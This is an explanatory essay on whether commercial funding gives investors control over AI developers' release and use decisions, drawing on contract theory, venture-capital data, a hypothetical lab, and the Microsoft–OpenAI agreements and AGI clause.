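# Does commercial funding of AI development mean corporate control over its release and use?

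## Paying for AI, profiting from it, owning it and controlling it

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the organisations that design and train AI models. Training a large model takes a lot of compute, meaning chips and data-centre capacity, and most of the money for it now comes from companies and investors who expect a return. Some of these funders also sell the developers chips or cloud services, and a few compete with them. Google, for example, owns DeepMind and has bought shares in its rival Anthropic.

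The developer of an AI model must decide when to release it, to whom, and what customers may do with it. Those decisions also affect people who have no dealings with the company, since a capable model can help criminals as well as engineers. Funders have a financial stake in them, because a model earns nothing until somebody can use it. Does funding the developer also give them control over these decisions?

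Answering yes could mean that no developer can take commercial money and keep control over the release and use of its AI. A single counterexample would refute that claim, but an agreement that gives the developer control on paper is a convincing counterexample only if the developer could exercise that control when the funder stood to lose money. Answering yes could also mean that most developers who take enough commercial money eventually lose some control. One counterexample would not refute this second claim, which matters more to anyone founding, funding or regulating a developer. It is also harder to settle, because there are only a handful of large developers to learn from.

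"Corporate control" is also ambiguous, because an AI developer is usually a company itself. It can exclude every investor from its decisions and still rush a model to market for the revenue. Writers on corporate governance call it mission drift when commercial aims gradually replace a stated public purpose. This can happen without any funder giving an order, so evidence of drift is not by itself evidence that funders are in control.

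### Why donations were not enough

OpenAI (2015) announced its founding as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its backers, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business, had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years. OpenAI (2024) later reported receiving only $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk. It also received cloud credits and discounts worth $1.8 million from Amazon and $50 million or more each from Microsoft and Google.

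OpenAI's founders had assumed that progress would depend more on good ideas from top researchers than on supercomputers. They changed their minds as it became clear that the most advanced systems would keep using more compute. By 2019 they estimated that they would have to raise about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The $10 billion was more than seventy times the cash donors had given. That October, Fortune ran an article titled *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019).

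OpenAI wrote its account while arguing for a new corporate structure that would suit investors, so it had a reason to stress how little donors could do. The sums it raised later still support that point. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) closed a funding round with $122 billion in committed capital, roughly 890 times those early cash donations. Individual investors who bought in through their banks supplied over $3 billion of it, more than twenty times what the donors gave. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported a further $11 billion in November.

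Anthropic's figures are similar in scale. It raised $65 billion in the spring at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026). In November it raised about $91.6 billion before fees from its initial public offering, and another $26.0 billion by selling shares privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia (Anthropic, 2026).

Donors seem unlikely to match this. But a lab needs that much money only if it aims to train the most capable models at the same pace as rivals who are also raising tens of billions. A lab willing to study smaller models could still run on donations.

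### A small invented lab

Suppose a lab called Fernhill has twelve researchers and wants $40 million to train a model that finds and repairs software faults. A shipping company, Corrigan, offers the money. Corrigan could get two kinds of things in exchange.

Economic rights are claims on a developer's profits, revenue or sale value. For example, Corrigan might ask for a tenth of what the model earns over ten years. Control rights are powers to decide or block what the developer does, such as votes, a board seat, a veto, or a clause that requires Corrigan's consent before Fernhill takes some step. The same $40 million could buy economic rights, control rights, both or neither.

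If Corrigan settles for only its tenth, it has a toll, which is a claim on part of the revenue or returns from the resulting AI, with no power over its release. In a year when the model earns $100 million, Corrigan receives $10 million. If Fernhill's tests show the model writing working attacks on hospital computers and the lab shelves it, Corrigan receives nothing and has no ground for complaint.

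Shelving the model is a release decision, a choice about whether, when, to whom and in what form to make a model available. Fernhill could instead have sold access over the internet while keeping the model on its own machines, supplied it to only ten security firms, or released it with open weights, which would let anyone download its trained parameters and run it. Fernhill's use policy is separate and sets rules on what customers may do with the model, for instance that they may test only systems they own. A funder can influence release without influencing use, or the reverse. Corrigan, for example, might have no say over the release date but still have a contractual right to build the model into its own products.

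A small change to the deal makes this division less clear. Suppose it also guarantees Corrigan a minimum payment of $5 million a year, starting in the third year, whatever the model earns. Corrigan still has no vote and no veto. But if Fernhill shelves its only model, it now has to get $5 million a year from another source or go bankrupt, and everyone at the lab will know this when they read the test results. Corrigan's economic right now puts pressure on the release decision. Much of the disagreement about real developers is about this kind of pressure, and how much of it a lab can bear before its formal freedom means little in practice.

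### Boards, charters and share classes

A company's board of directors, a small group with legal authority over the business, holds most of the formal control. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, but it leaves daily management to the executives. The company's charter, a founding document filed with the state, sets out the company's purpose, its classes of shares and the rights each class carries, including votes for directors. All shares in a class carry the same rights.

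A share normally carries both economic and control rights, and companies usually separate the two by issuing different classes of share. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* (2024) gives the example of Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose Class A shares have one vote each, Class B shares ten, and Class C shares none. At the end of 2023 Google's two founders held 86.5 per cent of the Class B shares, which gave them 51.5 per cent of the votes with about 6 per cent of all Alphabet shares. They could therefore outvote all the other shareholders, who held about 94 per cent of the shares. Anthropic has gone further, with five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale to the public (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026).

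A charter can also change what directors owe to shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that in the typical American corporation, shareholders elect the board and the board aims to maximise value for them. OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are instead public benefit corporations (PBCs), whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects.

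### What each kind of funding gives the funder

Funding ranges from a gift, which gives the funder no rights, to the purchase of the whole company. The table shows the rights that usually come with each type of funding, and the parties can add to these by contract.

| Form of funding | What the funder may take | What the funder may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | Nothing | Whether to give again |
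| Grant | Nothing, apart from reports on the work | What the money is for; sometimes more, by agreement |
| Advance purchase | The product, or access to it, once it exists | The specification and delivery terms of its own order |
| Loan | Repayment with interest | Little while payments arrive, though loan agreements often restrict further borrowing; after a default, often what happens to pledged assets |
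| Capped return | A share of profits up to a fixed multiple of the investment | Only what the contract adds |
| Revenue share | A percentage of sales | Only what the contract adds, such as a right to inspect the accounts |
| Non-voting share | A share of profits and of the sale value, with no ceiling | Nothing on general company matters; often a say on changes to the rights of its own class |
| Voting share | The same as a non-voting share | Who sits on the board, and major steps such as a merger, in proportion to its votes |
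| Outright purchase | All the profits | Everything, unless the purchase agreement reserves something |

A funder's control over an AI developer does not depend only on how much it pays. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. The grant was "not an investment" and brought no equity, according to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). But it gave the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, a seat on OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee the lab's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money itself. A donor can therefore hold control rights without economic rights, and noncommercial funders can also buy influence over a developer.

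OpenAI's first commercial investors accepted capped returns without control of the company. OpenAI (2019) limited first-round returns from its new for-profit company to 100 times the investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Investors signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's published statement of principles came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. That investors agreed to these terms counts against the view that commercial funders always insist on control, although the first round raised only a little over $100 million. OpenAI has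 since moved to ordinary shares.

Loans seem to give lenders little control by comparison. OpenAI had a bank credit line of about $4.7 billion in March 2026 and had drawn none of it. Debt matters more when a developer depends on it for compute. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes one such case, in which $42 billion of notes at 9 per cent interest cover Anthropic's rent for chips from Broadcom. Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 is at the far end of the table.

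Some terms fit none of these rows because they govern when the money arrives. Amazon agreed to put $50 billion into OpenAI's March round, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, as Rijo reported. The developer remains free to miss the target in each case, so neither condition is strictly a control right. But missing it is expensive, and a revenue target makes it more expensive to hold back a model that would have sold well. These conditions work much like Corrigan's minimum payment, on a far larger scale.

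### Four answers

Common Wealth, a British think tank, argues that funding brings control even without ownership. It says OpenAI became a Microsoft "satellite" with Microsoft's first $1 billion investment in 2019, because the money bought privileged access to OpenAI's models and a chance to steer its work.

Others think a developer can separate control from funding by design. After a restructuring left OpenAI's nonprofit with a minority of the shares, Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit". He was defending his own company's arrangement, but his legal claim is specific enough for outsiders to check.

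*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* accepts that OpenAI and Anthropic limited their shareholders' power, but argues that this will not protect their missions because the pressure to put profit first comes from "superstakeholders", meaning staff and suppliers with large stakes in future profits. The chapter's main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive. He was back within days, after employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

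The remaining view is that insulating a company from investors is itself dangerous, because it leaves great power with a few people whom outsiders cannot easily remove. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, expressed a mild form of this view in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Anthropic has a trust whose five financially disinterested trustees can appoint most of the company's directors. Frazier said that choosing the trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also called the company's structure one of the most interesting governance experiments he had seen.

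These views conflict less than they first appear to, partly because Taylor and Common Wealth mean different things by control. Taylor means a nonprofit's legal power over a company, while Common Wealth means the ability to steer what a lab works on, which a funder can have without appointing anyone. Both could be right about OpenAI. The *Amoral Drift* chapter in effect explains how, describing a board that had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but could not make the dismissal last.

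## When investors demand control and when they accept a return without it

Corrigan and Fernhill sign their agreement before the model exists. Neither knows what it will be able to do, who will try to misuse it or what rivals will have released by then, so they have to leave most release decisions open. It therefore matters who makes those decisions later. If they could list every result that tests on the model might produce, and agree what the lab would do about each one, Corrigan would have little reason to want a vote, because the board would have nothing left to decide.

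Economists call such a contract incomplete. Grossman and Hart (1986) built a theory of ownership on this idea in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*. They divide rights over an asset into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else and belong to the owner. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of books from a printer and then learns that another print run would be profitable. The contract does not mention another run, so the owner of the printing press decides whether to do it. The two will probably reach an agreement, but the printer can charge more because it is free to refuse.

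In a company, residual rights sit mainly with the board and the shareholders who elect it. An investor might offer to own the lab but promise to leave release decisions to the researchers. Grossman and Hart doubt that an owner can make such a promise binding, because residual rights are by definition powers that nobody could spell out beforehand. Their argument seems weaker when the parties can name the type of decision, as in a charter that gives all release decisions to a separate committee. But somebody would still have to appoint the committee and decide whether a cheaper version of an old model counts as a release.

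Investors also have a selfish reason to leave some control with the people doing the work. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) explains that a manager who needs an owner's permission to carry out an idea may have to share the gains from it, and so has less reason to come up with one. In 1990 Hart and John Moore extended the theory to larger groups and concluded that people whose skills are indispensable to an asset should own it. Buying a company gives the buyer little power over a manager it cannot replace. The same would be true of buying a lab whose researchers could all leave.

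### Founder control, investor control and control that shifts

Aghion and Bolton (1992) used these ideas in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* to ask how an entrepreneur with no money and a wealthy investor should divide control. In their model, the investor cares only about money, while the entrepreneur also cares about "private benefits" that the investor does not share. Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, gives the examples of satisfaction in the work, a better reputation and jobs for incompetent relatives. The value a founder places on keeping a dangerous AI system off the market would also count as a private benefit, even though most of the people protected are outsiders. Aghion and Bolton's model does not count the effects on those outsiders, so it understates the harm from investor control when a release would hurt the public.

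The two parties sign a contract and the investor pays. Later they learn how the project is going, and whoever has control makes a decision that the contract could not prescribe. The returns come after that decision.

Hart illustrates the conflict with an entrepreneur who owns a tenth of a project and gets a private benefit worth $100 from keeping it going. If closing the project early would save $200, the entrepreneur and the investor would be better off overall if it closed. The investor would close it, but the entrepreneur would keep it open, because closing it would bring the entrepreneur only $20 and lose the whole $100 benefit. If closing would save only $80, they would be better off overall if the project continued. The entrepreneur would continue it, but the investor would still close it because the investor puts no value on the private benefit.

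The entrepreneur and the investor could try to bargain. When the entrepreneur has control and closing would save $200, the investor can offer more than $80 to close the project, and both gain. When the investor has control and closing would save $80, the entrepreneur would have to offer at least $72 to keep the project open, but the entrepreneur has no money, which is why they needed an investor. An investor can therefore buy a decision from an entrepreneur more easily than the reverse.

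Aghion and Bolton compare three ways to allocate control:

- **The entrepreneur always decides.** This protects the private benefits, but the investor may not get its money back, and in that case it will not invest. Goldstein, in *Financial Contracting*, a set of lecture notes from the Wharton School, shows that later bargaining may not help. The entrepreneur can demand payment for taking the profitable decision and so keep the gain from it.
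- **The investor always decides.** The investor is more likely to get its money back, but it will sometimes destroy something that the entrepreneur valued more than the money at stake.
- **Control depends on results.** The contract names something that both sides can verify, such as earnings, and gives control to one or the other accordingly. The investor decides in the circumstances where pursuing money does least damage, and in enough of them to expect its money back. The entrepreneur decides in the rest.

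The third arrangement can work when both of the others fail. Investors usually take over when the company does badly, much as lenders do after a default. Hart points out that the model does not require this. If a company had outgrown its founder, investor control might make more sense in good times. He suggests that contracts rarely work that way because founders would not work hard for a success that got them replaced.

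Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, recalls that in the first version of the model, the entrepreneur and the investor disagreed about which investments would succeed, and there were no private benefits. Colleagues almost unanimously advised the two economists to drop this approach. That version may fit AI developers at least as well, since a lab and its investors can both care about safety and still disagree about how dangerous an AI model is.

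Such disagreement is also relevant to the main theoretical objection to this work. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that when both parties can observe something but a court cannot, a well-designed contract can still get them to reveal it, so they need not leave it out of the contract. According to VoxEU, an economics website, this argument is why nearly all of Hart's recent work ignores residual control rights. The objection seems less damaging here because it assumes that both parties observe the same thing. A lab and an investor could read the same test results and honestly report different levels of danger.

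### A lab that needs $100 million

Suppose Fernhill now wants $100 million for a larger model. Several investors, including Corrigan, would provide it if they expected to get at least that much back (ignoring interest). Releasing the model to everyone as soon as it is ready would bring in $150 million. Fernhill could instead hold it back and sell it only to a few security firms it has vetted, which would bring in $110 million in case A and $70 million in case B. Corrigan takes the first $100 million of revenue, and Fernhill keeps the rest.

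| Decision | Total return | Corrigan receives | Fernhill keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, either case | $150m | $100m | $50m |
| Hold back, case A | $110m | $100m | $10m |
| Hold back, case B | $70m | $70m | $0 |

In case A, Corrigan gets its money back whatever Fernhill decides, so it does not need a vote. Fernhill bears the full $40 million cost of holding back the release and can weigh that cost against the harm it expects from an early release.

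In case B, holding the model back costs Corrigan $30 million. Fernhill's founders may say they expect to release the model, but they have also said that safety comes first, and Corrigan has to take that seriously. It will either refuse to invest or ask for the right to decide on release. With that right, it would order the release and get its $100 million. The founders would have $50 million and a model on the market that they consider unsafe.

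Corrigan would still lose money in case B even if the founders were open to a deal. Suppose they value holding the model back at $60 million. They would agree to release it only if they could keep at least $60 million of the $150 million, which would leave at most $90 million for Corrigan. Corrigan would foresee this loss and not invest.

An investor can therefore fund a lab without control if the lab could repay the investment even after making its least profitable choice. Hart gives the same condition for an entrepreneur to keep all the decision rights and owe the investor a fixed sum. The condition also limits how much a lab can raise this way. In case B, Fernhill could raise $70 million without giving up control if somebody who did not need repaying supplied the other $30 million. At OpenAI's scale, 30 per cent of the March 2026 round would be almost $37 billion, far more than donors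 have ever given it. Profits from earlier models could also cover that share. Bolton notes that cash reserves are useful even when the investor has control, because the entrepreneur can pay the investor to accept the decision the entrepreneur prefers. With $30 million in the bank, Fernhill could compensate Corrigan for holding back.

However, investors in AI developers mostly hold shares, which give them an interest in the release decision even in case A. Corrigan would need ten elevenths of the returns to get $100 million out of $110 million. The same share of $150 million is about $136 million. Corrigan could still invest without a vote, but a release would now earn it about $36 million more, so it would have a reason to press for a release.

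### Uncertainty, later rounds and bargaining power

Investors rarely know in advance which case they are in. Suppose the two are equally likely and Corrigan expects Fernhill to hold back in both. Corrigan would get only $90 million on average, even if it took everything the model earned, so it would not invest without some control. It would invest if the contract let it decide in case B alone, since it would then get $100 million in either case. Control under such a contract shifts with results, and Fernhill remains free to decide in case A.

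A higher return can also make up for a lack of control. If case A had an 80 per cent chance, Corrigan could let Fernhill decide everything in exchange for a claim of $107.5 million instead of $100 million. Corrigan would lose money in case B but break even on average.

The arithmetic is the same if Corrigan knows it is in case B but sees only a 20 per cent chance that Fernhill will hold back. Corrigan would again accept $107.5 million and no vote. It is therefore hard to tell whether investors give up control because the lab can afford to hold models back or because they do not believe it will, and either may be the reason.

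Later funding rounds make the condition harder to meet. If Fernhill raises $100 million in case A and then needs another $30 million to finish the model, it must repay $130 million, which the $110 million from holding back doesn't cover. The lab has then moved from case A to case B even though its market hasn't changed. It can avoid this only if its returns grow as fast as the money it owes. A lab that will soon need more money must also consider what the next investors will want, even if its current investors have no rights.

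The example also assumed that investors compete for the deal. If Corrigan were the only company with $100 million to spend, it could demand control in case A as well. When the condition holds, an investor can do without control but may still demand it. Competition among investors can help a lab, for instance by letting it keep full control in exchange for a slightly larger payment.

### What venture capitalists asked for

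*Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Stromberg, 2003) compared theories of this kind with the contracts that venture capitalists (VCs) sign when they invest in young companies. Fourteen VC firms provided the contracts for 213 investments made in 119 companies between December 1986 and April 1999. More than half the companies were in information technology, software or telecommunications. Kaplan and Stromberg already had a relationship with the VC firms, so the sample was not random, and it probably favours larger and more established investors.

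The contracts allocated several kinds of rights separately:

- **Cash-flow rights**, meaning claims on the company's value, went roughly 50 per cent to VCs, 30 per cent to founders and 20 per cent to others, such as employees.
- **Voting rights** favoured the VCs more. They had a majority in 53 per cent of rounds even if the managers met all their targets, and in 69 per cent if the managers missed them.
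- **Board seats** were more balanced. VCs had a majority in 25 per cent of cases and founders in 14 per cent. In the other 61 per cent neither did, and directors acceptable to both sides held the deciding votes.
- **Liquidation rights**, which determine who gets paid first if the company closes, put VCs ahead of founders in all but one of the 213 rounds.

Control depended on the company's performance, much as Aghion and Bolton's model predicts. In 18 per cent of rounds, the company's results could change who held voting control. One contract gave the VCs voting control if earnings fell below an agreed level, and another gave them three more board seats if the company's net worth fell too far. The VCs also agreed to give up most of their control if the company did well enough. In 95 per cent of rounds, their special shares would turn into ordinary ones if the company listed on the stock market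 at a high enough price, typically three times what they had paid.

Founders also lost control as they came back for more money. VCs had a voting majority regardless of results in 41 per cent of first rounds and 71 per cent of fourth and later rounds. For founders the figure fell from 21 per cent to zero. These published figures contradict Hart, who had reported two years earlier that VCs had less control in late rounds. Kaplan and Stromberg think VCs were asking for more control in return for more money. VCs were also more likely to have voting control if a company had no revenue yet, and less likely if its founder had already built a successful company.

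Some VCs paid in stages, releasing part of the money only when the company reached a milestone. Staged payment usually came with control rather than replacing it. VCs had a secure voting majority in 65 per cent of first rounds with staged payments and 28 per cent of those without. Amazon's conditional $35 billion for OpenAI, by contrast, does not come with a majority of the votes.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to the largest AI developers. The median round in the study was $4.5 million, and OpenAI's March round was about 27,000 times larger. The study also did not cover disputes over withholding a product for the public's sake. Its clearest lesson for AI is that founders tend to keep less control the more money they need.

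### Influence without legal rights

All of this assumes that a funder's power comes from written rights. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the organisational theorists Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that it often comes from the organisation's need for what the funder supplies. Every organisation depends on outsiders for things such as money, materials and customers, and those outsiders can ask for something in return. They have more influence when the organisation badly needs what they supply, when they are free to give it to somebody else, and when few others can supply it. This is known as resource dependence theory.

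Suppose Corrigan owns no part of Fernhill but rents it all the compute it uses, on a contract that ends next year. No other supplier has enough chips. Corrigan wants to offer Fernhill's new model to its own customers in the spring, and Fernhill's researchers would prefer to test it for another six months. Corrigan has no right to insist. But Fernhill's managers know they will soon need to renew the contract, so they may choose a spring release without Corrigan asking, an influence that would not appear in any contract between the two companies.

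Economists also recognise that a supplier can have power over a company without owning any of it. In his Nobel lecture, Hart describes a power plant built next to a coal mine. Their contract does not specify the coal's ash content, and years later the plant needs low-ash coal, which costs the mine more to produce. The mine can charge heavily for the change because bringing coal from elsewhere would be expensive. The plant could have protected itself by buying the mine, or by building at an equal distance from several mines and accepting higher transport costs. An AI developer that rents compute from several companies makes a similar choice.

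Hart's mine example still relies on a legal right, the owner's right to decide what to dig. To find out who has power over an organisation, Pfeffer and Salancik would look less at its charter than the contract theorists would, and more at what it could not replace. This makes their theory harder to test, because almost any decision that pleases a supplier could look like a sign of the supplier's influence, even if the developer would have made it anyway. Dependence can also be mutual, since a company that has built data centres for one large customer may need that customer as much as the customer needs it.

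### What the theories predict for AI developers

Under the contract theory, a developer with strong revenue and many willing investors should be able to raise money without giving up control. Some of Anthropic's largest investors hold non-voting shares, which is consistent with this. The theory also predicts that investors will want more control over developers that are unproven, short of money or likely to turn down profitable releases.

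OpenAI's investors of 2019 look like an exception. The company had little revenue, and they accepted that they might lose everything for the sake of its mission. Their returns were capped at 100 times the investment, which helps to explain why. They could expect to break even with a 1 per cent chance of the full payout, or with a 2 per cent chance of success and a 50 per cent chance that OpenAI would then withhold its technology. Investors who bought in at a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026 cannot reason this way, since a hundredfold return would require OpenAI to be worth about $85 trillion. They depend much more on ordinary sales, so on this theory they should care more about what OpenAI releases and when.

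If control shifts to investors when a developer does badly, the developer has the most freedom over release when its models are selling well. That might be reassuring, since the most successful developers may also have the most capable models. It is more worrying if a developer has fallen behind, is running out of money and has one dangerous model left to sell. Investors would then have the right to decide whether to release the model and a strong reason to do so.

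Resource dependence theory instead predicts that a pension fund with a large stake but no special role will have little influence, because the developer could sell those shares to another investor. A company that supplies most of a developer's compute should have a lot of influence, whether or not it owns shares. The theory also predicts that developers that want to stay independent will sign contracts with several suppliers, even at a higher price.

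The two theories differ most clearly on a funder that has no vote but supplies compute the developer cannot get elsewhere. If the funder wanted an early release and the developer's board did not, the contract theory would predict that the board gets its way. Pfeffer and Salancik would expect the board to give in, or never to raise the matter. If the funder instead had a contractual veto but was easy to replace, the contract theory would predict that the funder prevails, while Pfeffer and Salancik would expect the developer to.

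## What a funder can secure by contract: Microsoft and OpenAI

By early 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, more than any other investor, but it could not appoint a director. According to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft's voting rights went little beyond the usual protections for a financial investor. Agreements signed in 2019 and 2021 had allowed it to name one member of the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement dropped that right. Microsoft's other rights came from commercial contracts, which gave it a share of OpenAI's revenue, let it build OpenAI's models into its own products, and for several years made it the only cloud company that could host them.

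Microsoft and OpenAI describe their contracts in short public statements. The Competition and Markets Authority, which investigated whether Microsoft had taken control of OpenAI, deleted many details from its published decision at the companies' request. Terms that affect release may therefore still be secret.

### The first investment and the cap on returns

Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In return, OpenAI made Microsoft's Azure its exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI thought that building a product to cover its costs would change its focus, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them.

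Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, quoted OpenAI's chairman, Greg Brockman, as saying that the company had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". He added that it would not license anything if doing so went against its mission. On his account, Microsoft was first in line only for what OpenAI chose to sell.

Microsoft's return had a cap, but OpenAI declined to disclose its size. First-round investors, for example, could receive at most 100 times their investment. If one of them put in $10 million and its share would be worth $5 billion without the cap, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $4 billion.

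Suppose OpenAI withholds a model, and the investor's share before the cap falls from $5 billion to $3 billion. The investor still receives the capped amount of $1 billion, and the nonprofit bears the whole $2 billion loss. If the share fell to $600 million, the investor would lose $400 million. It could not stop OpenAI in either case, but it would have a reason to complain only in the second. A cap therefore weakens an investor's interest in release if the company earns enough to reach it. Below the cap, the investor wants more sales, as any shareholder does.

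A lower cap is easier to reach. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft, which invested another $10 billion in January 2023, would get nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns until it reached its own cap. That share is very large, but it entitles Microsoft only to money.

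### Licences and the funder's own releases

In June 2020 OpenAI launched its first commercial product, an application programming interface (API). Customers' software could send text to models on machines that OpenAI controlled and get text back. The most powerful of these models was GPT-3. That September Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3, while OpenAI (2020) told its customers that the deal would not affect their access through the API.

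Both statements could be true because the exclusivity applied to the code. A Microsoft spokesperson told Gizmodo that the licence gave the company "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model", so that it could integrate the technology directly into its products. OpenAI's other customers could use GPT-3 only through the API.

A licence like this affects release much more directly than a toll does, because the licensee can offer the model to its own customers without waiting for the developer to sell something, as the holder of a toll must. Microsoft was in the position imagined earlier for Corrigan. It had no say over OpenAI's release date, but it had the right to build the model into its own products.

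The 2023 agreement widened this right. It let each company "independently commercialize" the technology, and Microsoft (2023) planned to use OpenAI's models across its consumer and business products and to sell developers direct access through Azure. OpenAI (2023) emphasised that it was still a capped-profit company governed by its nonprofit. OpenAI also kept the right to decide which models to develop, so Microsoft's right to sell its models did not include the right to order new ones.

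The public terms do not settle whether Microsoft could sell a model that OpenAI had finished but wanted to hold back. The Competition and Markets Authority mentions several restrictions on how each company may commercialise the technology, but redacted most of the details. Under terms published in October 2025, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research extend to models intended only for research or internal use. Microsoft may therefore have some access to unreleased models, but not necessarily permission to sell them. If it did have permission, a decision by OpenAI's board to withhold a model would not stop Microsoft from selling it.

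### Exclusivity and consent

Microsoft's exclusive licence stopped OpenAI from giving the same rights to anyone else, though OpenAI kept identical rights to its own technology. OpenAI also had to host all its models and services on Azure. Together, these terms limited who could distribute a model and where, but neither gave Microsoft a veto over its release.

The Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft's position as compute supplier had hampered OpenAI's sales and its work with some companies that used other clouds. The contracts also contained consent provisions. In the first half of 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about collaborating with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the company seems to have built its product with OpenAI's API instead. Deletions in the Authority's decision make it unclear whether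 Microsoft refused. In the same period, Apple asked about putting ChatGPT features into its devices, and Microsoft appears to have been content for OpenAI to make that deal.

UK merger law distinguishes "material influence", the ability to affect a company's policy, from "de facto control", the ability to determine it. The regulator concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but not control, partly because OpenAI had found other investors and acted against Microsoft's interests on several occasions. Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence since 2019. OpenAI at first denied this, but in autumn 2024, when it was planning a restructuring and had more reason to complain, it gave the regulator examples of Microsoft's leverage. The regulator also read both companies' internal documents, so it did not have to rely on their word.

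"Policy" in this test means a company's behaviour in the market. The published examples concern partners and sales channels, and none shows Microsoft deciding whether a model was safe to release.

### The AGI clause

The phrase "pre-AGI technologies" in the 2019 announcement reflects an unusual term in these contracts, the AGI clause. Microsoft could use what OpenAI built on the way to AGI, but OpenAI kept exclusive rights to AGI itself. If OpenAI built AGI, its nonprofit board could decide who else could have it, and Microsoft would have no right to distribute it despite having helped pay for it.

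Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare this too early, according to Fortune (2025). The AGI clause was a safeguard for the public but also a possible way out of the contract for OpenAI, and Microsoft could not easily tell which of these would motivate a declaration. OpenAI also had a strong reason not to declare AGI, since doing so would have antagonised its main supplier of compute.

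The definition of AGI also changed. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by comparison with human workers, which leaves much room for dispute in court. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts a report by the technology publication The Information that the 2023 agreement used a financial test. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That maximum was about $100 billion, while OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was about $3.5 billion.

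A financial test suits a contract better than a test of intelligence because both sides can verify profits more easily, as Aghion and Bolton's model requires. But this test depended on what the systems were *able* to earn, so the two companies could still have disagreed about whether it was met. It also fits the clause's original purpose badly, because a system could be extremely dangerous without being able to earn $100 billion, and Microsoft would keep its rights to it. By the time the test was met, OpenAI would be able to pay its early investors everything it owed them, so the clause had come to protect Microsoft's return at least as much as it protected the public from Microsoft.

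### The October 2025 agreement

OpenAI wanted to replace its capped-profit structure with a public benefit corporation, and Microsoft had some leverage over the change. OpenAI told the Competition and Markets Authority that Microsoft had an incentive to use the proposed restructuring to increase its influence in other areas. The regulator classed the right behind this leverage as an ordinary investor protection, but thought the way Microsoft may have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence. A right that looks purely financial can therefore help a funder get other terms.

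The two companies signed a new agreement in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion, or roughly 27 per cent of the company. The old cap no longer limited what those shares could earn. In the earlier example, an investor whose uncapped share was worth $5 billion would now keep all of it, but lose $2 billion if OpenAI withheld a model and the share fell to $3 billion. Removing the cap gave Microsoft more to gain from a model's release, but no new power over release decisions.

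OpenAI also contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, about 70 times its 2024 revenue. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had replaced full exclusivity in January 2025 and gave it the first chance to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. The purchase commitment does not determine what OpenAI releases, but it resembles the minimum payment in Corrigan's second deal with Fernhill because OpenAI must pay even if it holds back a profitable model.

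The agreement weakened the AGI clause in two ways. An independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. More importantly, Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and would now include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI did not publicly define these guardrails or say who would enforce them. Verified AGI would still end Microsoft's exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods, though that access would end in 2030 anyway.

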